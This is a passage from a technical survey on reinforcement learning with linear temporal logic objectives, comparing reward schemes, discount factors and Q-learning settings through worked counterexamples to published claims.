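A solver that knows the MDP can find the right ε-actions by working backwards from the accepting pairs, but a learner has to find them by trial and error. The difficulty of learning therefore depends on the number of wrong ε-actions available as well as the number of states.

In one example by Hahn and colleagues, a supply of milk falls from 12 units to 0, one unit per step. One of five labels, "more than 0" to "more than 3" and "empty", must eventually hold forever. (The paper joins the five conditions with "and", which no run could satisfy, so "or" must be meant.) Only "empty" ever does. If an LDBA offers five ε-actions at every step and the learner chooses uniformly among these and the one ordinary action, the learner completes all 12 steps without a premature guess about once in two billion runs. In the experiment, the learner failed to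 find the best policy with a 7-state LDBA but succeeded with a 275-state "slim" automaton, a good-for-MDPs type that never offers more than two choices for a label.

Delaying the guess can also help. In another example, the learner takes chocolates from five boxes, and the total must eventually stay odd. The total alternates between odd and even until the learner picks an empty box. The standard 3-state LDBA allows the guess at any odd total, which is usually too soon. A 4-state version allows it only after two odd totals in a row, and with the same training settings, only this version reliably led to the best policy.

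Some automata let the learner recover from a wrong guess within the same run. For $\mathsf{F}\,\mathsf{G}\,x\vee\mathsf{G}\,\mathsf{F}\,y$, the usual LDBA makes the learner commit permanently to one side of the "or". Hahn and colleagues designed an automaton that lets the learner guess that $x$ will hold forever, return if the guess is wrong, and choose again any number of times. It improved learning on a test problem full of misleading early signs, but they had to build it by hand.

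## Choosing a reward whose best policy best satisfies the formula

In the product MDP, satisfying an LTL formula means visiting accepting pairs infinitely often. Q-learning cannot maximise the probability of this directly, because it needs a reward after each step. The designer therefore has to choose rewards and discounts so that the policy with the highest expected return is also the most likely to satisfy the formula.

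Ideally, the return would be 1 for a run with infinitely many accepting visits and 0 for any other run, so that the expected return would equal the satisfaction probability. This is impossible with bounded rewards and a fixed discount factor below 1, because two runs that agree for long enough have almost the same return, even if only one of them satisfies the formula. The published rewards can therefore only approximate the ideal, and some do so poorly.

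### Rewards and penalties from Rabin pairs

Sadigh and colleagues built their product with a deterministic Rabin automaton, whose pairs $(F_i,I_i)$ name what a run must eventually avoid and what it must keep visiting. As Hahn and colleagues describe the method, each pair has its own reward function, which pays for a transition as follows:

$$\rho_i=\begin{cases}-R_- & \text{if the transition is in } F_i,\\ R_+ & \text{if it is in } I_i,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

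Sadigh and colleagues claimed that if some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, then for at least one pair, every policy that maximises the reward does too, provided the ratio $R_-/R_+$ is large enough and the discount factor is close enough to 1.

Hahn and colleagues refute the claim with a robot on a two-by-two grid. The robot starts in one corner. Call its neighbour in the same row dock A, its neighbour in the same column dock B, and the opposite corner the hazard. The action "rest" keeps the robot where it is. The action "go" moves it to the other cell in its row with probability $p$ and to the other cell in its column with probability $1-p$. The robot must avoid the hazard and eventually stay in one dock forever:

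$$(\mathsf{F}\,\mathsf{G}\,A\ \vee\ \mathsf{F}\,\mathsf{G}\,B)\ \wedge\ \mathsf{G}\,\neg\mathit{hazard}.$$

This is easy to satisfy with certainty. The robot goes once, which takes it to one of the docks, and then rests.

The Rabin automaton has one pair for each dock, and the reward for dock A pays nothing for resting in dock B. A robot that lands in dock B will therefore go again, which takes it to the hazard with probability $p$ and back to the start with probability $1-p$. If $x$ is its probability of settling in dock A, then

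$$x=p+(1-p)^2x,\qquad\text{so}\qquad x=\frac{1}{2-p}.$$

The same calculation for dock B gives $1/(1+p)$. With $p=1/2$, both probabilities are 2/3. A learner that trains with each reward in turn and keeps the better policy still fails a third of the time.

Adding the two rewards would not help. With the usual pair for "eventually always", every step in dock A is also a step outside dock B, so it receives $R_+$ from one reward and the penalty $R_-$ from the other. Since the penalty has to be much larger than $R_+$, resting in either dock would give a negative total reward.

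The right pair depends on which dock the robot reaches, but the reward fixes the pair before the run begins. Later methods avoid this problem by using LDBAs, whose Büchi condition has no pairs to choose from.

### A constant reward at accepting states

The simplest reward for a Büchi condition pays the same amount at every accepting visit. Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, in *Logically-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use this idea with a single discount factor $\gamma<1$. For automata with several accepting sets, they keep a list of the sets that the run still has to visit, called the accepting frontier. The learner receives a fixed reward $r>0$ when it visits a set on the list, which then drops off. When the list runs out, it starts again. (As printed, the update rule leaves the list empty for good after the first visit if there is only one accepting set. The proofs assume that the rewards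 continue, so this must be a slip.)

Their claim that the policy with the highest expected reward also has the highest satisfaction probability is false in general, because the reward also depends on how often the visits occur.

Suppose a robot must visit its charger again and again, and has two choices at the start. "Patrol" takes it round a ten-step loop, so that it is at the charger at steps 10, 20, 30 and so on. "Gamble" takes it straight to the charger with probability 0.2, where it stays forever, and otherwise into a trap. Patrol satisfies the requirement with probability 1 and gamble with probability 0.2. With a reward of 1 for each step at the charger, their returns are

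$$\text{patrol: }\ \frac{\gamma^{10}}{1-\gamma^{10}},\qquad\qquad \text{gamble: }\ 0.2\cdot\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

Dividing gamble's value by patrol's gives $0.2\,(1+\gamma^{-1}+\dots+\gamma^{-9})$. Each of the ten terms in the brackets is at least 1, so gamble is worth at least twice as much as patrol for every discount factor between 0 and 1, and tuning $\gamma$ cannot fix the reward.

Hahn and colleagues give a four-cell example with the same flaw. One action satisfies the formula with certainty, but if all accepting transitions earn the same reward, the policy that maximizes average reward chooses a risky action whenever its probability of success exceeds 1/2.

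The later and longer account by Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2019), in *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance*, contains a proof that shows where the argument goes wrong. It assumes that the expected return from a state $s$ under a policy $\pi$ has the form

$$U^\pi(s)=M(s)\cdot\Pr\nolimits_\pi(\text{the run reaches an accepting end component}),$$

where $M(s)$ is the same for all policies. If this were true, maximising one side would maximise the other. But in the example, $M$ is more than ten times as large for gamble as for patrol, because the robot collects rewards at every step instead of every tenth step.

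A weaker result in the same paper holds for a single accepting set. A policy that satisfies the formula with probability 0 makes only a finite expected number of accepting visits, so its return stays bounded as $\gamma$ approaches 1, while the return of a policy with a positive satisfaction probability grows without limit. For $\gamma$ close enough to 1, the best policy for the reward therefore has a positive, though possibly very small, satisfaction probability. Hasanbeig and colleagues say only that a suitable $\gamma$ exists, and how large it must be depends on the unknown transition probabilities.

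Since the return is not a probability, Hasanbeig and colleagues estimate the satisfaction probability separately. They count transitions during training and run value iteration on the observed frequencies. Storing the counts uses some of the memory that model-free learning saves.

The frontier is useful when no policy can satisfy the formula. Suppose a robot must visit three rooms repeatedly, but one of them is locked. If the automaton had a single accepting set, visited only after a full round, the learner would never receive a reward. With the frontier, it receives one reward for each of the two open rooms and then no more. Hasanbeig and colleagues argue that the learner therefore learns the policy that visits the most accepting sets, which they call the closest to satisfying the formula.

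They also address the objection by Oura and colleagues that the learner cannot observe what is on the list. They state that the list depends only on the automaton's current state, which the learner already has. Their proof orders the "always" subformulas by containment, which does not seem to cover requirements that are independent of each other. In the corridor with the charger and the loading bay, the automaton can be in the same state every time the robot passes the middle cell, but the list contains the bay when the robot is coming from the charger and the charger when it is coming from the bay.

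### Ending the run at an accepting transition

Hahn and colleagues remove the effect of frequency by turning the problem into reachability. They choose a number $\zeta$ between 0 and 1 and add to the product a state $t$ that no action can leave. Whenever the run takes an accepting transition, it moves to $t$ with probability $1-\zeta$ and otherwise continues. The learner then maximises the probability of reaching $t$, with a reward of 1 on arrival and no discounting. It does not need to know the transition probabilities, because it can simulate the random move to $t$ itself.

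A run with $k$ accepting transitions survives all the coin tosses with probability $\zeta^k$, so it reaches $t$ with probability

$$1-\zeta^k.$$

This probability is 1 if the accepting transitions never stop, whether they occur at every step or once every thousand steps. In the charger example, patrol has value 1 and gamble has value 0.2 for every choice of $\zeta$, and these values equal their satisfaction probabilities.

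The remaining error comes from runs that take a few accepting transitions and then no more. A run with three accepting transitions should receive no reward, but it receives $1-\zeta^3$, which is 0.271 for $\zeta=0.9$ and 0.030 for $\zeta=0.99$. Moving $\zeta$ towards 1 reduces this error without changing the reward for successful runs.

The error has a simple bound. Fix a memoryless policy and let $a$ be its probability of an accepting run in the product. Let $f$ be the expected number of accepting transitions before the run settles in a BSCC. Since $1-\zeta^k\le k(1-\zeta)$, the probability $p(\zeta)$ of reaching $t$ satisfies

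$$a\ \le\ p(\zeta)\ \le\ a+(1-\zeta)f.$$

There are only finitely many memoryless deterministic policies, so there is a smallest gap $\delta$ between the best satisfaction probability and the next best. Let $f_{\max}$ be the largest value of $f$ over these policies and all starting states. If

$$(1-\zeta)\,f_{\max}<\delta,$$

the false credit is too small to lift a worse policy above the best one, and maximising $p(\zeta)$ maximises the satisfaction probability. For example, if the best policy succeeds with probability 0.90, the next best with 0.85, and no policy expects more than three accepting transitions before settling, any $\zeta$ above about 0.983 is safe. But neither $f_{\max}$ nor $\delta$ is available to someone who does not know the MDP.

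Hahn and colleagues also prove that the choice of $\zeta$ does not matter if some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1. That policy reaches $t$ with probability 1. Any other policy that does so cannot have a path to a rejecting BSCC, because a run would have a positive chance of entering the BSCC before a coin toss sent it to $t$, and it could not reach $t$ from there. The other policy therefore also satisfies the formula with probability 1.

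The guarantee holds only when the reward is maximised exactly, and the differences in value between policies can be too small to learn from. One of the test models has two chains of states. The first has accepting transitions along its length but ends in a rejecting component, while the second has none until it reaches an accepting component. If the first chain has 20 accepting transitions and $\zeta=0.5$, the two choices are worth about 0.999999 and 1. The second is still strictly better, but sampling noise easily hides the difference.

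The same difficulty arises with the two docks from the discussion of finite-sample guarantees, where the robot slips out of dock B with probability 0.0001 per step. Once the automaton has guessed that the robot will stay, every step in the dock is accepting. The formula for dock B's value is then the same as for its discounted return, with $\zeta$ in place of $\gamma$, so the value is again 0.99 for $\zeta=0.99$. Lowering it to 0.5 requires $\zeta=0.9999$, which is about as close to 1 as the slip probability is to 0.

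### Discounting only when a reward is paid

The coin tosses add noise, and the learner can avoid them by using their average effect. At each accepting visit, it receives a reward of $1-\eta$ and multiplies everything that follows by $\eta$, where $\eta$ takes the place of $\zeta$. At all other states there is no reward and no discount. A run with $k$ accepting visits earns

$$(1-\eta)\,(1+\eta+\eta^2+\dots+\eta^{k-1})=1-\eta^k,$$

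the same as its probability of reaching $t$. Researchers call this eventual discounting, because time costs nothing until the next accepting visit.

Hasanbeig and colleagues include such a discount as an optional setting in their later paper, with a factor $\eta$ where the reward is positive and 1 elsewhere. It fixes the error in their proof for successful runs. With a constant reward $r$, every run with infinitely many rewards earns $r/(1-\eta)$, so the factor $M$ no longer depends on how frequently the rewards come. Runs that eventually fail still earn some false credit, so $\eta$ has to approach 1. (Their printed formula counts the rewards at each state separately. A loop with ten accepting states would then earn ten times as much as a loop with one. Multiplying the discounts along the whole run avoids this.)

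Neither version applies a discount between accepting visits. Bozkurt and colleagues object that Q-learning may then converge to wrong values, because the Bellman equations can have more than one solution.

### Two discount factors

Bozkurt and colleagues therefore add a very weak discount between accepting visits. Their reward $R_B$ and discount $\Gamma_B$ depend on whether the current product state is in the accepting set $B$:

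| Current state | Reward $R_B$ | Discount $\Gamma_B$ |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting | $1-\gamma_B$ | $\gamma_B$ |
| Any other | 0 | $\gamma$ |

The return of a run multiplies each reward by the discounts of all the states before it:

$$G=\sum_{i=0}^{\infty}R_B(s_i)\prod_{j=0}^{i-1}\Gamma_B(s_j).$$

With $\gamma=1$ this would be eventual discounting. With $\gamma<1$ every step discounts the future, so the Bellman equations have exactly one solution.

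The price is that slow progress lowers the return again. Consider a loop of ten steps with one accepting state, such as the patrol, and let $V$ be the value at the accepting state. The robot earns $1-\gamma_B$ there, discounts by $\gamma_B$ once and by $\gamma$ nine times, and is then back where it started. Therefore

$$V=(1-\gamma_B)+\gamma_B\gamma^9V,\qquad\text{so}\qquad V=\frac{1-\gamma_B}{1-\gamma_B\gamma^9}.$$

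The value should be 1, since the robot is certain to keep visiting the accepting state. It is 0.918 with $\gamma_B=0.99$ and $\gamma=0.9999$, but only 0.105 if both discount factors are 0.99. With both at 0.99, the learner wrongly chooses gamble, because from the start patrol is worth about 0.095 and gamble about 0.198. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.9999 makes patrol worth about 0.917 and gamble about 0.2, so the learner chooses patrol.

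Moving both discount factors towards 1 together does not help. Writing $n$ for the number of other steps in the loop, here 9, Bozkurt and colleagues derive the bound

$$V\ \ge\ \frac{1}{1+n\,\dfrac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma_B}-n(1-\gamma)}.$$

If the two factors are equal, the fraction in the denominator is always 1, and for the ten-step loop $V$ tends to 1/10. For $V$ to approach 1, the fraction itself has to vanish:

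$$\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma_B}\ \to\ 0.$$

For example, a designer can set $1-\gamma=(1-\gamma_B)^2$, so that the discount between visits, $\gamma$, approaches 1 much faster than the discount at visits, $\gamma_B$. The table shows both kinds of error. The third column gives the return of a run that makes three accepting visits in a row at the start and none afterwards, which should be 0. The last column gives the value of the ten-step loop, which should be 1.

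| $\gamma_B$ | $\gamma$ | Three visits, then none | Ten-step loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9999 | 0.271 | 0.992 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.030 | 0.105 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.003 | 0.100 |
| 0.99 | 0.9999 | 0.030 | 0.918 |
| 0.99 | 0.99999 | 0.030 | 0.991 |

Raising $\gamma_B$ reduces the false credit but makes each reward smaller, so $\gamma$ must also rise to keep the value of the loop high. In their experiments, Bozkurt and colleagues used the settings in the last row.

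Their main theorem states that, under any memoryless policy, the value of every state tends to the probability of visiting $B$ infinitely often. Let $P$ be that probability from some state. Let $m$ be the expected number of steps until a successful run first reaches an accepting state of its final BSCC, and $m'$ the expected number until an unsuccessful run enters a rejecting BSCC. The proof places the value $v$ between two bounds:

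$$\gamma^{m}\,v_{\min}\,P\ \ \le\ v\ \le\ \ P+(1-\gamma_B^{\,m'})(1-P).$$

Here $v_{\min}$ is the lowest value of any accepting state inside a BSCC, which tends to 1 by the bound on $V$. The lower bound accounts for the time a successful run takes to reach its final BSCC and the gaps between its visits to accepting states there. The upper bound accounts for the reward collected by runs that end in a rejecting BSCC, on the pessimistic assumption that every step before they reach it is an accepting visit. Both bounds tend to $P$.

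Because the limit is a probability, the learned value estimates the chance of success, unlike the value under a constant reward. The best policy is also correct before the limit is reached, because there are finitely many memoryless deterministic policies. There is therefore a threshold $\gamma'<1$ above which every policy that maximises the return also maximises the satisfaction probability.

The threshold depends on the smallest difference between the satisfaction probabilities of two policies, and on how slowly runs progress. If gamble succeeded with probability 0.95 instead of 0.2, $\gamma=0.9999$ would be too low, because patrol's value would be only 0.917. With $\gamma=0.99999$, patrol's value is about 0.991, which is higher than gamble's. Bozkurt and colleagues prove that a threshold exists but give no way to compute it from quantities a learner would know.

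### Rewards that grow with the number of visits

With two discount factors, one number controls both the false credit at the start of a run and the size of later rewards. *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees* (Shao and Kwiatkowska, 2023) separates these effects by adding a counter to the product. A state is then a triple $(s,q,n)$ of a system state, an automaton state and the number of accepting visits so far, capped at a chosen maximum $K$.

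An accepting visit at count $n$ pays a reward $R_n$ between 0 and an upper limit $U$, and the discount for that step is $1-R_n$. All other steps pay nothing and have the discount $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is close enough to 1 to ignore, a run that collects the rewards $r_1,\dots,r_k$ earns

$$1-(1-r_1)(1-r_2)\cdots(1-r_k).$$

With $K=0$ all rewards equal $U$, and the method is the same as that of Bozkurt and colleagues with $\gamma_B=1-U$.

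Shao and Kwiatkowska designed the counter for systems in which some accepting states are easy to find but don't lead to satisfying the formula. In their experiments the reward grows linearly, $R_n=U\cdot n/K$, with $U=0.1$ and usually $K=10$. The first three visits give rewards of 0, 0.01 and 0.02. (The 0 technically violates their definition, which requires positive rewards, but this is harmless.) A run with three visits receives about 0.030 in total, as it does with $\gamma_B=0.99$. But once the counter is full, each visit gives 0.1, instead of the 0.01 it gives with $\gamma_B=0.99$. With $\gamma=0.9999$, the ten-step loop then has a value of 0.992, compared with 0.918 for $\gamma_B=0.99$. Growing rewards thus combine the low false credit of $\gamma_B=0.99$ with the high loop value of another setting.

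The advantage holds only if failing runs make few accepting visits. After ten visits, a failing run has earned 0.372 with the growing reward and 0.096 with a constant discount of $\gamma_B=0.99$.

The counter does not have to make the learning problem larger, because the best policy for the formula depends only on the system state and the automaton state. The learner stores one value for each combination of system state, automaton state and action, and uses the counter only to compute the reward. Shao and Kwiatkowska state that Q-learning still converges to an optimal policy with this method. During training, each stored value mixes rewards from different counts, but in an accepting loop the counter soon reaches $K$ and the reward stops changing.

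They also try to say how large $U$ and $\gamma$ should be, which the earlier papers do not. They use three quantities:

- $C_\varnothing$ is the expected number of accepting visits before a run enters a rejecting BSCC.
- $C_{\mathcal F}$ is the expected number of non-accepting states on the way to an accepting BSCC.
- $N$ is the expected number of steps between accepting visits inside an accepting BSCC.

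Their rule is

$$U=\frac{1}{C_\varnothing},\qquad\qquad \gamma=1-\frac{1}{C_\varnothing N+C_{\mathcal F}}.$$

In a grid world where both $C_\varnothing$ and $C_{\mathcal F}$ are at most about 10 and $N=1$, this gives $U=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.95$.

The rule for $U$ allows values that are too large. Suppose one route passes ten accepting states and then ends in a trap. Another leads with probability 0.5 to an accepting state where the robot can stay forever, and otherwise straight to a trap. Here $C_\varnothing=10$, so the rule gives $U=0.1$. With a constant reward of 0.1, the first route earns $1-0.9^{10}\approx0.651$ and the second at most 0.5, so the learner chooses the route that never satisfies the formula. The growing reward leads to the right choice in this case, because the first route then earns only 0.372, but the stated guarantee covers every choice of rewards up to $U$, including the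 constant one.

A safe rule must also account for the gap between policies. Under Hahn and colleagues' bound, the product of $U$ and the expected number of false visits must be smaller than this gap. In the example the gap is 0.5, so $U$ must be below 0.05. The first route then earns at most about 0.401, and the second earns more if $\gamma$ is close enough to 1.

For users who know the number of states $|S|$ and the minimum transition probability $p_{\min}$, Shao and Kwiatkowska suggest bounding $C_\varnothing$ and $C_{\mathcal F}$ by $|S|/p_{\min}$, and $N$ by $|S|$. These bounds can be far too small. For example, a chain might have ten accepting states followed by a trap, with each step moving forward with probability 1/2 and otherwise returning to the start. Reaching the trap requires ten forward moves in a row, which takes 2,046 steps on average. Nearly all of these steps are accepting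 visits, but the suggested bound is only $11/0.5=22$.

A correct general bound is $|S|/p_{\min}^{|S|}$, because from any state the run reaches a BSCC within $|S|$ steps with probability at least $p_{\min}^{|S|}$. For this chain the bound is 22,528. It grows exponentially with the number of states, so it is of little use for choosing $U$ in a large system. A designer needs more specific knowledge, such as how many accepting visits a run that fails the formula can make.

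### Average rewards

The long-run average reward per step has no discount factor, but with a reward of 1 at each accepting visit, it again measures how often those visits occur. Patrol has an average of 0.1 and gamble an expected average of 0.2.

Rewriting Hahn and colleagues' reduction as an average-reward problem avoids this flaw. The learner receives 1 for every step in the new state $t$ and 0 everywhere else. A run that reaches $t$ stays there, so its average reward is 1 however long it took to arrive. The expected average reward therefore equals the probability of reaching $t$. This version preserves the same properties as the original reduction, and $\zeta$ still has to be close enough to 1.

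Palasamudram and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Le and colleagues that does not require the user to find a threshold. It translates the LTL formula into an average-reward problem on a product MDP, then solves a sequence of discounted problems with discount factors that approach 1. This works because, in a finite MDP, the policies that are best for the discounted reward above some discount factor are also best for the average reward, a property called Blackwell optimality. The sequence eventually passes that discount factor, so the user does not need to know its value. With probability 1, the satisfaction probabilities of the learned policies converge to the best possible value.

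The learner cannot detect when it has passed the threshold, so it gives no signal when its current policy is good enough. This is consistent with the theorem that no sample size fixed in advance is enough for such formulas. Palasamudram and colleagues also criticise the method for depending on a schedule of discount factors unrelated to the structure of the MDP, and note that it comes without an implementation.

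### What each reward preserves

The first row of the table assumes a deterministic Rabin automaton, and the other rows assume an automaton that is good for MDPs. The "gap" in the last column is the difference between the best satisfaction probability and the next best.

| Reward | What its best policy preserves | Limit | What the user must know to choose safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rabin rewards and penalties (Sadigh and colleagues) | No general guarantee, even if probability 1 is attainable | None that works for every formula | No setting is safe in general |
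| Constant reward, one discount (Hasanbeig and colleagues) | A positive satisfaction probability, for a single accepting set | $\gamma\to1$ | A threshold for $\gamma$ that depends on the MDP |
| Ending the run with probability $1-\zeta$ (Hahn and colleagues) | The highest satisfaction probability | $\zeta\to1$, or any $\zeta$ if probability 1 is attainable | The gap and the expected number of false accepting transitions |
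| Eventual discounting | The same as ending the run | $\eta\to1$ | The same as ending the run |
| Two discounts (Bozkurt and colleagues) | The highest satisfaction probability, which the values approach | $\gamma_B\to1$ and $(1-\gamma)/(1-\gamma_B)\to0$ | The gap, the false visits, the time to reach a good BSCC and the time between visits there |
| Growing rewards (Shao and Kwiatkowska) | The highest satisfaction probability | $U\to0$ and $(1-\gamma)/U\to0$ | The same as for two discounts |
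| Average reward in the state $t$ (Hahn and colleagues) | The same as ending the run | $\zeta\to1$ | The same as ending the run |
| Average reward through a sequence of discounts (Le and colleagues) | The highest satisfaction probability, in the limit of learning | $\gamma\to1$ during training | Nothing, but the learner cannot tell when to stop |

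## Training with the reward: discount factors, starting values and rare rewards

Nearly every reward for LTL is correct only when its settings are close enough to a limit, but training requires specific values. A discount factor that is too low leads to the wrong policy, while one very close to 1 slows learning and lets wrong value estimates persist for a long time.

### How high the discount factor must be

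With ordinary discounting, the learner in the short/long example picks "long" only if $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.956. The reward with two discount factors gives the same condition, because a robot that stays in the goal forever collects a return of 1 there, and each step on the way multiplies that return by $\gamma$.

More generally, suppose a fast action succeeds with probability $p_f$ and a slow one with the higher probability $p_s$, but the slow one takes $d$ more steps. The learner picks the slow action only if

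$$\gamma>\left(\frac{p_f}{p_s}\right)^{1/d}.$$

All three numbers on the right are properties of the unknown MDP. If "long" took 99 extra steps instead of 9, the threshold would be 0.9959. If it kept the 9 extra steps but succeeded with probability 0.65 instead of 0.9, the threshold would be 0.9911. With both changes, it would be 0.9992. Shao and Kwiatkowska's rule for choosing their settings assumes a gap of about 0.5 between the best and next-best policies' satisfaction probabilities, but the gap in the short/long example is only 0.3.

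A designer could choose a very high $\gamma$, but value iteration may then need more rounds. The last column of the table gives the number of rounds after which the contraction guarantees that at most 1% of the initial error is left.

| $\gamma$ | Value of "short" | Value of "long" | Rounds for 1% of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.540 | 0.314 | 44 |
| 0.96 | 0.576 | 0.598 | 113 |
| 0.99 | 0.594 | 0.814 | 459 |
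| 0.9999 | 0.600 | 0.899 | about 46,000 |
| 0.99999 | 0.600 | 0.900 | about 460,000 |

The guarantee is very pessimistic for this MDP. Ten rounds are enough for any $\gamma$ because no run returns to a state it has left. The guarantee is more realistic for systems with loops, where an error keeps returning to the states it started from.

A $\gamma$ just above the threshold is also a poor choice. At 0.96, the two values differ by only 0.022, compared with 0.292 at 0.999. Using sampled returns to tell the actions apart therefore takes over a hundred times as many runs at 0.96 as at 0.999.

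When $\gamma$ is very close to 1, discounting barely penalizes delay. At $\gamma=0.99999$, a ten-step detour lowers the value by about 0.0001, a difference that sampling noise hides. For example, if a return is 1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise 0, a Q-learning estimate of it keeps fluctuating with a standard deviation of about 0.09 at a step size of 0.1, and about 0.009 at a step size of 0.001. The learned policy may then satisfy the formula but take unnecessary detours.

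Since nobody can compute the threshold in advance, it makes sense to train with several increasing values of $\gamma$ and measure the satisfaction probability of each resulting policy. If the probability stops rising, $\gamma$ is probably high enough, although a better but slower policy may need a still higher $\gamma$.

### What goes wrong at exactly 1

Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives* that the Bellman equation can have many solutions when the discount between accepting visits is exactly 1. Several published methods allow this setting, which would remove the threshold for $\gamma$.

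Their example has three states. From $s_1$, the action α leads to $s_2$ and the action β leads to $s_3$. Both $s_2$ and $s_3$ are absorbing, and only $s_2$ is accepting, so α is the right choice. With $\gamma=1$, the equations for the two absorbing states are

$$V(s_2)=(1-\gamma_B)+\gamma_B V(s_2),\qquad\qquad V(s_3)=V(s_3).$$

The first equation has the single solution $V(s_2)=1$, while any value of $V(s_3)$ solves the second. The correct value of $s_3$ is 0, since the robot never receives a reward there, but the solution $V(s_3)=2$ makes β look better than α.

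Capping all values at 1 would rule out this solution, but the problem would remain. If α reached $s_2$ with probability 0.9 and otherwise led to a trap of value 0, the learner would still choose β for any value of $s_3$ between 0.9 and 1.

Xuan and colleagues prove that, for a fixed policy, the correct values are the only solution if $\gamma<1$, or if $\gamma=1$ and every state in a rejecting BSCC has the value 0. When $\gamma=1$, rejecting BSCCs need this condition because they have neither a reward nor a discount to fix their values. Accepting BSCCs don't need it, because the run keeps returning to accepting states and each visit multiplies later values by $\gamma_B$. This discounting leaves only one solution, which is 1 in every state of an accepting BSCC. The states outside all BSCCs get their values from the BSCCs that the run can reach.

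When the transition probabilities are known, it is easy to meet this condition by starting all values at 0. A rejecting BSCC has no exits and no rewards, so each update there averages zeros and gives zero again. Xuan and Wang (2024), in *Convergence Guarantee of Dynamic Programming for LTL Surrogate Reward*, prove that the values of a fixed policy then converge even with $\gamma=1$. Let $n'$ be the number of non-accepting states outside the rejecting BSCCs. After $k$ rounds of updates, the largest error is at most

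$$\Big(1-(1-\gamma_B)\,p_{\min}^{\,n'}\Big)^{\lfloor k/(n'+1)\rfloor}$$

times the largest true value. From any of the $n'$ states, the run leaves this group within $n'$ steps with probability at least $p_{\min}^{\,n'}$. It then either visits an accepting state, where the discount $\gamma_B$ shrinks the error, or enters a rejecting BSCC, where the error is already 0.

Their test case is a chain with an accepting state $a$ and two other states, $b$ and $c$. The run moves from $c$ to $b$, and then back and forth between $b$ and $a$. All true values are 1, so the errors start at 1. With $\gamma_B=0.99$, they develop as follows:

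| Round | Error at $a$ | Error at $b$ | Error at $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.9801 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The largest error first falls in the third round, because the improvement has to pass from $a$ through $b$ to $c$. After that it falls by 1% every two rounds, so it takes 919 rounds to get below 0.01. The bound gives 1,377 rounds, which is reasonably close, but it is useless for larger systems with random transitions. With $p_{\min}=0.5$ and $n'=20$, it guarantees the same accuracy only after about ten billion rounds.

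Xuan and Wang leave value iteration and Q-learning to future work, because changing the policy can create new rejecting BSCCs. However, value iteration seems to converge to the correct values when it starts from 0. After $k$ rounds, the value of a state is the largest expected return that any policy can collect in $k$ steps. Rewards are never negative, so this value is at most the best total return. It is also at least what the best policy collects in its first $k$ steps, which approaches the best total return as $k$ grows.

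Even correct values may not identify a good policy. Hahn and colleagues describe a product MDP with one state and two actions. Both actions lead back to the state, but only one takes an accepting transition. Without a discount on time, both have the value 1, because a robot that takes the useless action can still take the useful one later. A greedy policy might therefore choose the useless action every time. Their program, Mungojerrie, avoids this by choosing at random among all actions with the highest value. A discount slightly below 1 also breaks the tie, because it multiplies the useless action's value by $\gamma$.

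### Starting values for Q-learning

Q-learning with $\gamma=1$ can get stuck even if its estimates start at 0. In the earlier example with rooms A and B, the robot can cross between them forever, or leave B and reach the goal with probability 0.5. If the first attempt to leave succeeds, the estimate for "leave" jumps to 1. The estimates for "cross" in both rooms then rise too, because the robot can still leave later.

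After more attempts, the estimate for "leave" falls back to about 0.5. If both estimates for "cross" have risen to 0.8 by then, they stay there, because each room's estimate now depends only on the other's. The greedy policy then crosses forever. Bozkurt and colleagues describe the same failure for starting values of 1, but here a single lucky run causes it.

A discount below 1 lets such errors fade, but slowly. In a rejecting loop of one state, each update with step size $\alpha$ multiplies the estimate by

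$$1-\alpha(1-\gamma).$$

With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, a false value takes about 4,600 updates to fall to 1% of its original size. With $\gamma=0.99999$ it takes about 4.6 million, and with $\gamma=1$ it never falls.

Some product states can be identified as having value 0 before training starts. The designer can use the automaton to find every automaton state from which no path leads to an accepting state. All product states that contain one of these should keep the value 0, and a training run can end as soon as it enters one. This covers violations such as entering a hazard, but not a room that has no charger and that the robot cannot leave, because the automaton contains no information about the room's exits. The learner needs $\gamma<1$ for regions like this.

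Starting values also affect exploration. If they are high, untried actions have higher estimates than actions that have already given poor results, so the learner tries every action early on. Shao and Kwiatkowska start all estimates at 0.2, twice their largest reward. This is safe with their $\gamma$ of 0.99, but with $\gamma=0.99999$ the same start could leave estimates in rejecting loops too high for the whole of training.

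If all starting values are 0, all actions have the same estimated value until the first reward, so the program should break ties at random. If it always takes the first action on its list, the learner explores only through the occasional random actions of the ε-greedy rule.

### Making rare rewards easier to find

Whatever the discount factor, a learner can't learn from a reward it never receives. One remedy is to reward partial progress. Suppose a robot must visit five rooms again and again, and before training it enters rooms uniformly at random. If the automaton checks the rooms in a fixed order and accepts only after the last one, the first reward comes after 25 entries on average. If the automaton records visits in any order, the average falls to about 11.4. If it also gives a reward for each new room, the first reward comes with the first entry.

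The accepting frontier of Hasanbeig and colleagues rewards each new set in this way, and the bit vector of Oura and colleagues also makes the record part of the state. Rewarding single rooms gives a little credit to runs that never finish a round. Such a run can earn at most four rewards, which total $1-0.99^4\approx0.039$ with $\gamma_B=0.99$.

Shao and Kwiatkowska use a technique they call counterfactual imagining to learn more from each step. The system's next state depends on its current state and the action, but not on the automaton's state. After one real step, the learner can therefore compute what would have happened from every automaton state and update all the corresponding estimates.

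In the corridor, suppose the robot steps out of the loading bay while the automaton is in the state "charger next", and so earns no reward. The same step would have taken the accepting transition if the automaton had been in "bay next", so the learner also updates its estimate for that step in "bay next", with a reward. Q-learning allows such updates because it does not require its samples to come from the policy it is learning.

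The technique also reduces the damage from premature guesses. If an ε-action has sent the automaton into its trap, the learner would normally learn nothing about the formula from the rest of the run, but with counterfactual updates it can still improve the estimates for all the other automaton states. Each step takes more computation, in proportion to the size of the automaton. The robot still has to reach the loading bay at least once, because the technique adds no information about parts of the system it has never visited.

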